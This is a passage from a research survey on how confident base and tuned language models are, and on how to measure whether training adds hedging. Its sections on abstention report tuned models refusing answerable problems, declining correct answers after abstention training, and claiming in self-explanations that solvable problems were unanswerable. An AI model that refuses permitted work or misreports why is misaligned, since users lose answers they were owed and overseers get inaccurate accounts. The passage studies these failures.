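A researcher measures semantic confidence by asking the base model the same question many times at temperature 1, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the largest group's share of the samples. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Values below 1 favor the most likely answers and would overstate the model's confidence. At 1 the probabilities are unchanged, so an answer with a probability of 30% should appear in about 30% of the samples.

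Suppose a base model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Sampled text | Number of samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "Canberra, in the ACT" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

Seven of the ten answers mean Canberra, so the semantic confidence is 70%. Counting identical strings instead would have given 40%. If seven answers had meant Sydney, the semantic confidence would still have been 70%, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

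Grouping answers takes some judgment. Nakkiran and colleagues used simple text rules for mathematics problems, where the final answer is a number or formula. For other questions, they used a separate language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to extract a short answer from each sample and group answers with the same meaning. In the example, treating "Canberra, in the ACT" as a different answer would have lowered the confidence to 60%.

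Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, which is too high when the model's top answers are about equally likely. If two answers are equally likely, whichever appears more often will make up about 62% of ten samples on average, because the samples rarely split evenly. With the 50 samples per question that Nakkiran and colleagues used, the figure is about 56%.

A base model is semantically calibrated if, across a set of questions, these confidences match how often its most common answers are right.

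### Why pretraining should produce calibration

Pretraining rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the text that comes next, not for estimating how often it is right. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration follows anyway. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its most common answer on a large set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training loss by making its most common answer a little less likely whenever it is 70% confident. Pretraining works to lower that loss, so it should already have made such a simple improvement.

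The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. If we treat each question as a choice between the most common answer and everything else, the average loss at 70% confidence is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. At 60% confidence it is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673, the lowest value that any single confidence level can reach on these questions. Lowering confidence by the same amount on every answer is enough to get this improvement, even if the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

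The model needs to recognize that it is facing one of these questions. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" begin with different words, so a model can make all three less likely only by adjusting the probabilities of its first token. To do that, it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to answer Canberra before it has written anything. If a model has no such estimate, the argument gives no reason to expect calibration.

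Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this argument, which is that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. This holds for any model and any way of grouping answers. The rest of the argument assumes that pretraining finds all the adjustments that are easy to learn. The main support for this assumption is a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues (2024) about a weaker claim. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments would lower the loss of the best network from a slightly larger family.

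Another conjecture is that an adjustment is easy to learn whenever the model can predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra circuit can make the adjustment if the model keeps a running estimate of how likely it is to reach its most common answer. This shows that a suitable circuit exists, but not that training will produce it.

This condition, that a model can predict its own answers, is useful for consistency training because a researcher can check it without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues checked it on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, using grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of final answers the model gave when sampled. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor when models wrote out their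 reasoning before answering, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

### What the experiments found

The early evidence came mostly from multiple-choice tests, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the token A, B, C or D. Nakkiran and colleagues cite two sources from that period, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Both are part of the evidence that base models tend to be calibrated at the level of single tokens and that reinforcement learning from human feedback often damages this calibration. It remained unclear whether the same was true of open-ended answers, where the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

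To find out, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew questions from four datasets:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions
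- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o found them hard

Each prompt began with five example questions and answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers used chains of thought only for mathematics.

| Model and answer style | Calibration |
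|---|---|
| Base model, word or phrase | Good in nearly every test |
| Base model, complete sentence | Good in nearly every test |
| Base model, chain of thought | Poor, with too little confidence |
| Instruction-tuned model, word, phrase or sentence | Often poor, usually with too much confidence |
| Instruction-tuned model, chain of thought | Poor, with too little confidence on GSM8K and too much on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

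The base models' calibration did not depend on their size, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model gets fewer questions right than a large one, but it is also confident less often. A small base model should therefore yield fewer base-confident questions, but its confidence on them should be no less reliable.

A comparison of three related Mistral models suggests that calibration depends on the kind of training that follows pretraining. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was fine-tuned and then trained with direct preference optimization to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, was not. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and preference optimization does not. Later training can also change how often a model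 abstains, which is separate from its calibration.

Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from how researchers question them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, in which the model plays an assistant replying to a user. Tuned models often begin such replies with a word like "Certainly", so the first token is a poor guide to the answer. Comparing a base model in a plain format with a tuned model in a chat format therefore changes both the training and the format.

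### When the base model and the tuned model disagree

A base model's confidence measures how often it gives its own most common answer, which may not be the tuned model's answer. Suppose the base model answers Canberra in 70% of its samples, the checkpoint before consistency training answers Sydney, and the final model says "it depends". The question counts as base-confident at a threshold of 65%, but the hedge replaced Sydney, which the base model gave in at most 30% of its samples.

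Disagreement between a tuned model and its base model is common. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs on two multiple-choice tests and found a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on medical questions and 46.7% on mathematics problems.

Researchers have met the same problem when trying to correct overconfidence in tuned models without an answer key. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, which lowers its confidence without changing which answer it prefers. Choosing that number normally requires labeled questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, considered choosing it to bring the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, but found that this makes the tuned model underconfident.

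Tuned models are usually more accurate than their base models, so the base model's confidence is too low for them. For example, the two models might disagree on 20% of questions, with the base model right on 30% of those and the tuned model right on 60%. Copying the base model's confidence would then leave the tuned model underconfident by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, across all questions.

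The other reason is that temperature scaling cannot change the order in which a model ranks the options. For example, on a question with two options, the tuned model might give the first more than 50% while the base model gives it only 30%. No temperature can bring the tuned model's probability for that option below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes both options equally likely. Enough questions like this will push the fitted temperature far too high for the others.

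Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) fits the temperature only on questions where the base model and the tuned model choose the same answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it cut the expected calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 to 8.6 percentage points. Temperature scaling with a small set of labeled questions reached 9.7. DACA can also use a base model that the tuned model was not trained from. With the Gemma-3-12B base model as the reference, it cut the error of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

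For hedging, the same principle would mean relying on the base model only where its most common answer matches the pre-consistency checkpoint's. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for treating questions where the answers differ separately. It compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with its instruction-tuned version layer by layer. The two models' intermediate predictions were similar throughout when they gave the same answer, but diverged sharply at one of the middle layers when their answers differed. Later training seems to have changed how the model arrived at the differing answers, which makes the base model's confidence a weaker guide to them.

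### Scoring the tuned model's answer with the base model

Another solution is to measure the base model's confidence in the tuned model's answer. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the base model the question followed by the tuned model's answer, and takes the average probability the base model assigns to the tokens in that answer as the confidence. The base model doesn't have to generate its own answer, so its confidence always refers to the tuned model's answer.

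| Dataset | Calibration error with the tuned model's own probabilities | Calibration error with the base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17 to 34 points | 3 to 11 points |
| MMLU | 11 to 26 points | 4 to 5 points |
| WebQuestions | 36 to 45 points | 16 to 20 points |
| SQuAD | 45 to 60 points | 21 to 32 points |
| Natural Questions | 44 to 56 points | 23 to 32 points |

The ranges cover three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The base model's probabilities were better on every dataset, but they were still far from calibrated on the last three. TriviaQA is the only dataset this study shares with Nakkiran and colleagues, and both found base models well calibrated on it. That result may not hold for other sets of factual questions.

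Part of the remaining error may come from the measure, because an average token probability is not the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model splits "Canberra" into two tokens and gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second, given the first, 0.98. The probability of the whole word is 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.59, but the average is 0.79. Extra words that are easy to predict would raise the average further without making the answer more likely to be right. Model size also affected the error here, unlike in the semantic confidence experiments. On TriviaQA, the error fell from 11.2 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4.4 with the 72-billion-parameter one.

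Tan and colleagues also found that later training does not destroy the base model's calibration. They trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's. Confidence computed from the mapped state had an average error of 18.6 points across all the tests, compared with 16.4 for the base model itself. So a tuned model's output can be overconfident even though its internal state still contains much of the information needed to correct it.

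SupportCal returns to the questions that DACA leaves out. When Luo, Lin and colleagues added them back at random, calibration improved until roughly 40% to 60% were included, then got worse. This suggests that some disagreements are informative, so SupportCal gives each one a weight.

When the base and tuned models disagree on a question, its weight is the product of two numbers. The first is the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer divided by its probability for its own top answer. If the base model gives 45% to its top answer and 40% to the tuned model's answer, this ratio is 0.89, and the disagreement is nearly a tie. If those probabilities are 80% and 10%, the ratio is 0.125. The second number is the average of the same ratio across one or more other base models. If that average is 0.7, the near tie gets a weight of 0.89 × 0.7 = 0.62. Questions on which the models agree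 keep a weight of 1.

| Test | No correction | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, average of 12 models | 31.9 points | 6.7 points | 5.1 points |
| Mathematics problems, average of 7 models | 26.4 points | 7.8 points | 5.7 points |

Using extra base models seems to help SupportCal. For Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, weighting by its own base model alone gave an error of 8.4 points, while the full method gave 6.1, the same as DACA. But SupportCal selects the extra base models that most support the tuned model's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from models chosen in advance. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it could not score free-form replies, and the list would not include "it depends".

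None of these methods can determine whether the tuned model is right on a particular question. DACA and SupportCal each apply one temperature to a whole group of questions, such as a dataset or a single MMLU subject, and all the errors above are averages over many questions.

### Calibration is an average

The same limit applies to semantic confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model has 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It is wrong on about 100 of them, and its confidence doesn't show which. If consistency training made the model hedge on exactly those 100, every hedge would be an improvement, even though the base model was confident on all of those questions.

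The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of question. The model could be right on 900 ordinary questions and wrong on 100 about popular myths, and still be calibrated on the full set. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model can easily tell that a question belongs to a certain group, it can also learn to adjust its confidence for that group. Their argument predicts calibration within such groups, which would make this problem less common. It applies to groups as distinct as trivia and algebra, but not when the model cannot tell a trick question from an ordinary one, or when the text it learned from contains the error.

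### Confident misconceptions

Pretraining rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. If 80% of the passages that answer a question repeat a myth, the model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 80%. It would then be well calibrated about what people write, even though the myth is false. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore expect datasets of common misconceptions, whose questions are not typical of the text a model learns from, to be an exception to their results.

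The best-known dataset of this kind is *TruthfulQA* (2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories. The best model in the original tests, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. It gave informative but false answers to 42% of the questions, often repeating a popular misconception. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as one would expect if they had learned the myths better. These figures measure truthfulness, not confidence, so they don't show on how many questions GPT-3 would have repeated the same myth in every sample.

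A semantic confidence of 100% does not rule out a mistake, because repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a later study of chat models, took trivia questions that two models had answered wrongly and sampled three more answers to each. All three repeated the mistake in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for Anthropic's Sonnet. The numbers are small, and neither model is a base model.

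Popularity can mislead a model even without an established myth. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions in which some wrong options were much better known than the right one. When the models chose a very popular option, they averaged 52% confidence but were right less than 3% of the time. About 29% of the errors were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were obscure. In that easier version, the right answer was also the most popular option, so a model with no knowledge of the subject could have picked it for its popularity alone. It is also possible that the models knew the answer and popularity drew them away from it in the harder version.

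A base model may be better at judging an answer than at producing one. Luo, Wang and colleagues also tried DACA on TruthfulQA. They asked each model whether a given answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. With the base model as reference, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 31.0 to 5.2 points. This is again an average, but it suggests that asking the base model to judge an answer could serve as a second check on questions where a misconception is likely.

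### Questions that need reasoning

A base model that has to give the result of a long calculation immediately will often guess, so its semantic confidence will be low. This is good calibration, because its accuracy is low too. But the model might reach the right result if it could write out the steps. A model that hedges on such a question may therefore have an ability that the short-answer test did not measure.

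Letting the base model reason first does not solve the problem. When Nakkiran and colleagues did this on grade-school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead. The wrong answers varied between chains of reasoning, so the correct answer was still the most common. A model might give the right answer in 55% of its samples on each of 100 problems and have the right most common answer on nearly all of them. A threshold of 80% would exclude all of these problems as too uncertain.

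The condition in the theory explains this. When a model has to work through a problem, it usually doesn't know at the first token what answer it will reach, so it can't have adjusted its confidence in that answer. Base confidence is therefore most useful on questions the model can answer from memory in a few words.

### Confidence and the style of the prompt

A base model can also give different answers to the same question depending on how the prompt is written. Dragonevskiy proves this for an imagined corpus by two authors who write equally often. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. Each author also prefers a different style and uses it with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the strength of the preference.

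Let ρ be 0.4. The author who asserts the claim then uses the first style 70% of the time, and the author who denies it does so 30% of the time. Since they write equally often, 70% of the text in the first style comes from the author who asserts the claim. A model that has learned this corpus perfectly will therefore give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second.

| | Prompt in the first style | Prompt in the second style |
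|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Most common answer | Yes | No |
| Semantic confidence | 70% | 70% |

A trader could sell the model a ticket on the claim for 0.70 in one style and buy it back for 0.30 in the other. The trader makes 0.40 whether or not the claim is true, and this profit always equals ρ. On the earlier incoherence scale, which measures profit per ticket, that is 0.20.

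For the comparison with a hedging model, the last row of the table matters more than the profit. Semantic confidence is 70% in both styles, but for opposite answers. A researcher who recorded only the percentage would class the question as base-confident in either style and miss that the model's more likely answer had changed. Sampling equally from both styles and pooling the answers would give 50%, which is the balance of opinion in the corpus.

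Using style to predict claims is correct for this corpus, because the style of a passage is evidence about who wrote it, and so about what it will claim. But a person who asks a question picks a style for reasons unrelated to the answer. Dragonevskiy's theorem describes a model that has already reached the lowest possible loss, so more data of the same kind or a larger model would not remove the effect.

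Real models give the same claim different probabilities in different formats. Dragonevskiy tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on Russian and English versions of each question. The average profit per ticket between the two versions was 0.15 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.02 for the 3-billion model and 0.06 for the 7-billion model. In the largest model, the two probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 13% of the claims. Dragonevskiy noticed this pattern only after the planned analysis, and says that a match with the theorem is not a test of it. Because the formats also differ in language, some of the gap could arise because a model is better at one language than the other.

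Wording can affect confidence within one language too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that switching to an equivalent prompt moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. The paper measured self-reported confidence, so the effect on semantic confidence may differ in size.

In Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model, the contradictions clustered on particular subjects. The median incoherence across negations and rewordings was zero for capital cities and for which of two people was older, but 0.48 for comparisons of river length, close to the maximum of 0.5. High confidence from a single prompt comparing the lengths of the Danube and the Rhine would therefore deserve little trust.

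## Choosing the earlier checkpoint

Any training stage between the pretrained base model and the final version can add or remove hedges, so the earlier checkpoint determines which changes a comparison covers. In this invented example, a developer asks four checkpoints the same 1,000 questions and counts the hedged answers.

| Checkpoint | Hedged answers | Change from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
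| After instruction tuning | 60 | |
| After training on human preferences | 130 | +70 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 90 | −40 |
| After consistency training | 140 | +50 |

Consistency training added 50 hedges. The increase would appear to be 80 if the developer compared the final model with the instruction-tuned checkpoint, and only 10 if they compared it with the preference-trained one. The correct figure of 50 is a net change, which might combine 70 new hedges with 20 that disappeared, so the developer also needs to compare the answers question by question.

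### What each reference can show

| Reference | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | Whether the model's sampled answers agreed before any later stage | Which later stage produced a hedge |
| Pre-consistency checkpoint | Which hedges appeared after consistency training began | Whether the firm answers they replaced were guesses |
| Checkpoints saved during consistency training | When hedges appeared, and what else changed at that point | Whether the consistency reward caused them |

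The base model is useful because its confidence on short factual questions is usually well calibrated. But it reflects what the model knew at one point in training, and later stages can teach the model new facts or weaken its recall of old ones. A developer should therefore use the last checkpoint before instruction tuning, after any "mid-training" on curated text.

The pre-consistency checkpoint is the best reference for deciding whether a hedge is new, but comparing against it can't separate the effect of the consistency reward from the effect of longer training. Separating the two requires a control arm trained for just as long without the consistency reward.

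Merging several specialist models into one, as the K2 Team did, complicates the choice. If a developer trained one of the specialists for consistency, the checkpoint from just before that training would lack everything the other specialists contributed. A fairer reference would be a second merge that differs only in leaving out that specialist's consistency training.

### An "Unknown" option and the hedges it produces

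A model can hedge heavily without any consistency training, even on questions it can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) showed this by adding a single word to the list of permitted answers.

Three commercial models attempted 1,000 logic problems. For each problem, the model had to say whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Half the problems came from FLD, a synthetic dataset whose proofs take up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, whose premises are in ordinary language. Every problem had a definite answer. The models then saw the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option.

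Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, from about 79% to about 60%, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 61.9% to 23.2% on FLD. The effect depended heavily on question format, since adding "Unknown" to four-option multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The meaning of the word mattered much less. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the irrelevant word almost as often, and one model's response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models were not choosing the extra option at random, though, since they chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on 600 further problems whose premises did leave the conclusion open.

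To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues took the problems on which they had abstained and removed the extra option. The models now got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% they would expect from guessing. This fits a model that knows the answers to about a third of the problems and guesses the rest. If α is the share it knows, it gets all of those right and half of the others:

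α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.661, so α = 2 × 0.661 − 1 = 0.322

Accuracy varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and dataset, which corresponds to a known share of 5% to 67%. The lowest accuracy, from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. That model abstained more than any other, which may have been justified.

The calculation also assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that was 66% sure of every answer would get the same score, but its abstentions would hide only partial knowledge, which is a weaker objection to them. Repeated sampling without the "Unknown" option could help distinguish these cases. A model that knew a third of the answers should answer those problems the same way nearly every time, while the answers of a model that was 66% sure throughout should split about two to one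 on every problem.

A model's own account of its hedges is a poor substitute for an earlier checkpoint. When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their abstentions, their responses described the problem as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, although every problem had an answer.

### Tracing the habit to instruction tuning

Ling and colleagues looked for the source of this habit in three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model: the pretrained base model, a version trained with supervised instruction tuning, and a version trained with reinforcement learning without prior instruction tuning.

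Ling and colleagues used the logit lens. Normally, only the output of a language model's last layer is converted into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if processing stopped there. They compared the log-probability of "Unknown" at each of 33 layers with and without the extra option. The table gives the average rise over the last eight layers and the equivalent multiplier on the probability, assuming the logarithms are natural.

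| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Rise in log-probability of "Unknown" | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.7 | about 110 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | 13.9 | about 1 million |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.63 | about 2 |

The multipliers are large partly because "Unknown" is a very unlikely answer when the prompt doesn't offer it, so they don't translate directly into rates of abstention. The ranking is more informative. Listing the option has some effect on the base model. Instruction tuning that model made the effect far larger, while training it with reinforcement learning alone almost eliminated it.

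The sharp rise came only in the late layers. Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that the late layers override an answer the model has already computed. Their evidence is indirect, because they tracked only the word "Unknown" and did not check whether the middle layers favored the correct answer.

The analysis of the commercial models' written reasoning doesn't settle it either. On problems where the models abstained, a separate classifier classified the reasoning as supporting the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%. The models' accuracy when they could no longer abstain is better evidence that they knew some of the answers.

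Ling and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches the habit because its examples use the same target reply for questions that have no answer and questions that are too hard for the model. The model may then learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever a problem looks difficult. In line with this, the commercial models abstained more often on problems with longer proofs, but some also abstained on more than 20% of problems whose proofs took only one to three steps.

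The effect also depends on model size. Ling and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 in four sizes. In the two smaller sizes, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, abstention on answerable problems rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two larger sizes, tuning still raised accuracy, but the difference in abstention between base and tuned models mostly disappeared.

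The gap closed because larger tuned models abstained less than smaller ones, while larger base models abstained more. Base models therefore also hedge when the prompt gives them an option to abstain. A developer can count abstentions when the model chooses from a fixed list of options, which is hard to do in open-ended text.

If a developer applied consistency training to one of the smaller instruction-tuned Gemma models and compared the result only with the base model, they would attribute abstentions caused by instruction tuning to consistency training. The mistake would be smaller with a larger Gemma model, at least on problems like these.

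The problems contained all the information the models needed, whereas answering a question about the length of the Danube requires remembering a fact. The effect may be larger or smaller for remembered facts.

### Stages that remove hedges

Other stages can make a model hedge less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The paper measures recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Caveats and expressions of uncertainty count as abstention, so recall covers many milder hedges as well as refusals to answer.

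To see how recall changes during training, they tested checkpoints from Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on the Llama 3.1 base models:

| Stage | Effect on recall |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Up for most kinds of question, sharply down for questions with missing context |
| Direct preference optimization | Up for most kinds of question |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Down |

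Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained too few examples with missing context, like the question about the dog. They suggest that the fall in the last stage came from rewarding clear-cut answers to mathematics and instruction-following tasks. They found the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter models.

Training for longer reasoning had a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the instruction-tuned models they were trained from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

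These results matter for a developer who applies consistency training after such a stage. Suppose an instruction-tuned model correctly asks for the dog's weight, stops doing so during reasoning training, and starts again during consistency training. The hedge is new compared with the pre-consistency checkpoint. An older checkpoint would show that the model used to give it, which makes it less likely that the hedge appeared only because it satisfied the consistency reward. When a hedge is new, it therefore helps to test the same question on the instruction-tuned checkpoint too, if one exists.

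Teaching a model just a few new facts can remove its ability to admit ignorance. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on invented facts or recent news, then asked them unrelated questions they had no way of answering. Before training, both models could say they didn't know. After ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters, human judges found no appropriate admissions of ignorance from either model with any of the three training sets.

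In one example, the question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The original Llama model said it had no information about this. The fine-tuned model answered that it was a 14-year-old boy, but the correct answer was Pope Francis.

Shen and colleagues largely prevented the damage. Their method freezes most of the model's parameters and adds copies of the training examples with the real names replaced by made-up ones. It penalizes the model for responding to these copies differently from the original model. Models trained this way appropriately admitted ignorance on at least 95% of the questions.

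If a developer mixes consistency training with training on new facts, the new facts might remove as many hedges as the consistency reward adds, leaving the total unchanged. A control arm trained on the same facts without the consistency reward would reveal this.

Shen and colleagues call the original instruction-tuned model the "base model", a common usage in fine-tuning research. Anyone using a finding about base models should check whether it concerns a model that has only been pretrained or the model the experiment started from.

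### Confidence and abstention can move separately

A stage can also make a model more overconfident without making it abstain less. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) followed four families of open models through three stages each. Its abstention test used 1,000 short factual questions and gave an abstention 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so answering raised the expected score only if the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Moon measured overconfidence separately, on 500 multiple-choice questions, as the average probability the model gave its chosen option minus its accuracy.

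| Model | Measure | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Abstention | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| | Overconfidence | 18 points | 26 points | 27 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | Abstention | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| | Overconfidence | 10 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | Abstention | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| | Overconfidence | 19 points | 25 points | 27 points |
| SmolLM3 3B | Abstention | 7% | 12% | 10% |
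| | Overconfidence | 16 points | 25 points | 23 points |

Preference training raised overconfidence in all four families, by an average of 9.3 points, while accuracy barely changed. Abstention stayed low in three families but rose sharply in OLMo 3. Because these comparisons use published checkpoints from four related training recipes, they don't isolate what in each stage caused the change. They do show that a developer can't infer a change in hedging from a change in confidence, or the reverse.

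Preference training mostly made the probabilities too high and left their order nearly unchanged. A model was still more likely to be right on questions where it was more confident. But a confidence of 80% at a preference-trained checkpoint may correspond to lower accuracy than the same confidence in the base model, so developers shouldn't apply a threshold set on the base model to a later checkpoint without recalibrating it.

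### Keeping the comparison fair

In Moon's tests, the wording of the prompt had a larger effect than any of these stages. Adding one line that told the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% under the same scoring rule, and from 4% to 54% without any scoring rule. With that line present, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A small difference between the prompts for two checkpoints could easily outweigh a real difference between the models.

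Comparing checkpoints on the same prompt can still be unfair if one of them cannot follow it. Moon tested a SmolLM3 checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning, and 99% of its replies ran into the length limit. The grader counted many of these unfinished replies as abstentions. When the rule required more than 50% confidence, this checkpoint appeared to abstain on 72% of questions, compared with 10% after fine-tuning. Moon attributes most of this difference to the model learning the expected format.

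Base models are prone to the same problem, which a few worked examples in the prompt can reduce.

The method of counting hedges can also create a false difference between checkpoints. Moon counted abstentions with a second language model as the judge, and with a rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure". OLMo 3's abstention rate was 70% both before and after its last stage of training when counted by the judge, but fell from 72.5% to 62.3% when counted by the phrase rule. The judge matched checked human labels on 97% of a random sample of replies, and the phrase rule on 84%, so the apparent fall probably reflects where OLMo 3 put its hedges more than how often it abstained.

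### What abstention training costs on answerable questions

Models trained specifically to abstain are a useful test of the pre-training checkpoint as a reference. They may abstain more often partly because they decline questions that the original model could answer, so a higher abstention rate alone is not enough to establish progress.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) made this comparison in *DECLINECRAFT*, using questions about the video game Minecraft. Their test has 700 questions answerable from an earlier version of the game's wiki and 300 about features that appeared later. For each question, the model receives five passages from the earlier version. It may also use knowledge from its training, and it should abstain if neither source is enough. Thakur et al. tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain, along with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models those researchers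 had started from.

| Model | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions, before and after | Answerable questions attempted after training | Accuracy on answerable questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 43.6% | 49.1% → 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 73.1% | 49.1% → 44.9% |

All three models became much better at declining unanswerable questions, but the two Trust-Align models also declined more than half of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The original model had scored 43.2% on those 395, which implies that it scored about 57% on the other 305. Training steered abstentions only weakly towards the harder questions, and the model lost many correct answers.

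The trained model's answers alone would not show this loss. Trust-Align 3B had an accuracy of 52.2% on the questions it still attempted, about the same as the original model's 50.3% on the questions it attempted. One can see how many of the missing answers would have been right only by going back to the original model.

Thakur and colleagues point out that their test differs from the conditions these models were trained for. Trust-Align was trained to answer only from the supplied documents, so its developers intended it to decline questions it could answer from memory but not from the documents. This is a reason to check what an earlier training stage was for before calling its hedges a defect.

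The Abstain-R1 result also shows why both models should be tested with the same prompt. Abstain-R1's developers trained it with a special prompt template, and Thakur and colleagues kept that template for the test. When they gave the same template to the original model, its correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7% without any training. The template can therefore account for 40 of the 52 points between the original model and Abstain-R1, leaving only 12 for the training. With the template, the original model also attempted fewer of the answerable questions (75.9%, close to the trained model's 73.1%).

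### Checkpoints saved during consistency training

The pre-consistency checkpoint and the final model show only the start and end of the change. Checkpoints saved in between can show whether hedging rose steadily or appeared suddenly, and whether the increase coincided with a change in accuracy or in the consistency reward.

The spacing between checkpoints has to suit the training run. He and colleagues' most stable runs collapsed at around 1,000 steps, so saving a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps could miss when such a model began to fail. Dragonevskiy's interval of 200 steps would give about five measurements over the same period.

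Each checkpoint should be compared with both the previous checkpoint and the model at step zero. If a model hedges on about 10% of 500 questions, the sampling error is roughly 1.3 percentage points. A one-point rise between neighboring checkpoints would be easy to dismiss as noise, even though ten such rises would double the rate of hedging.

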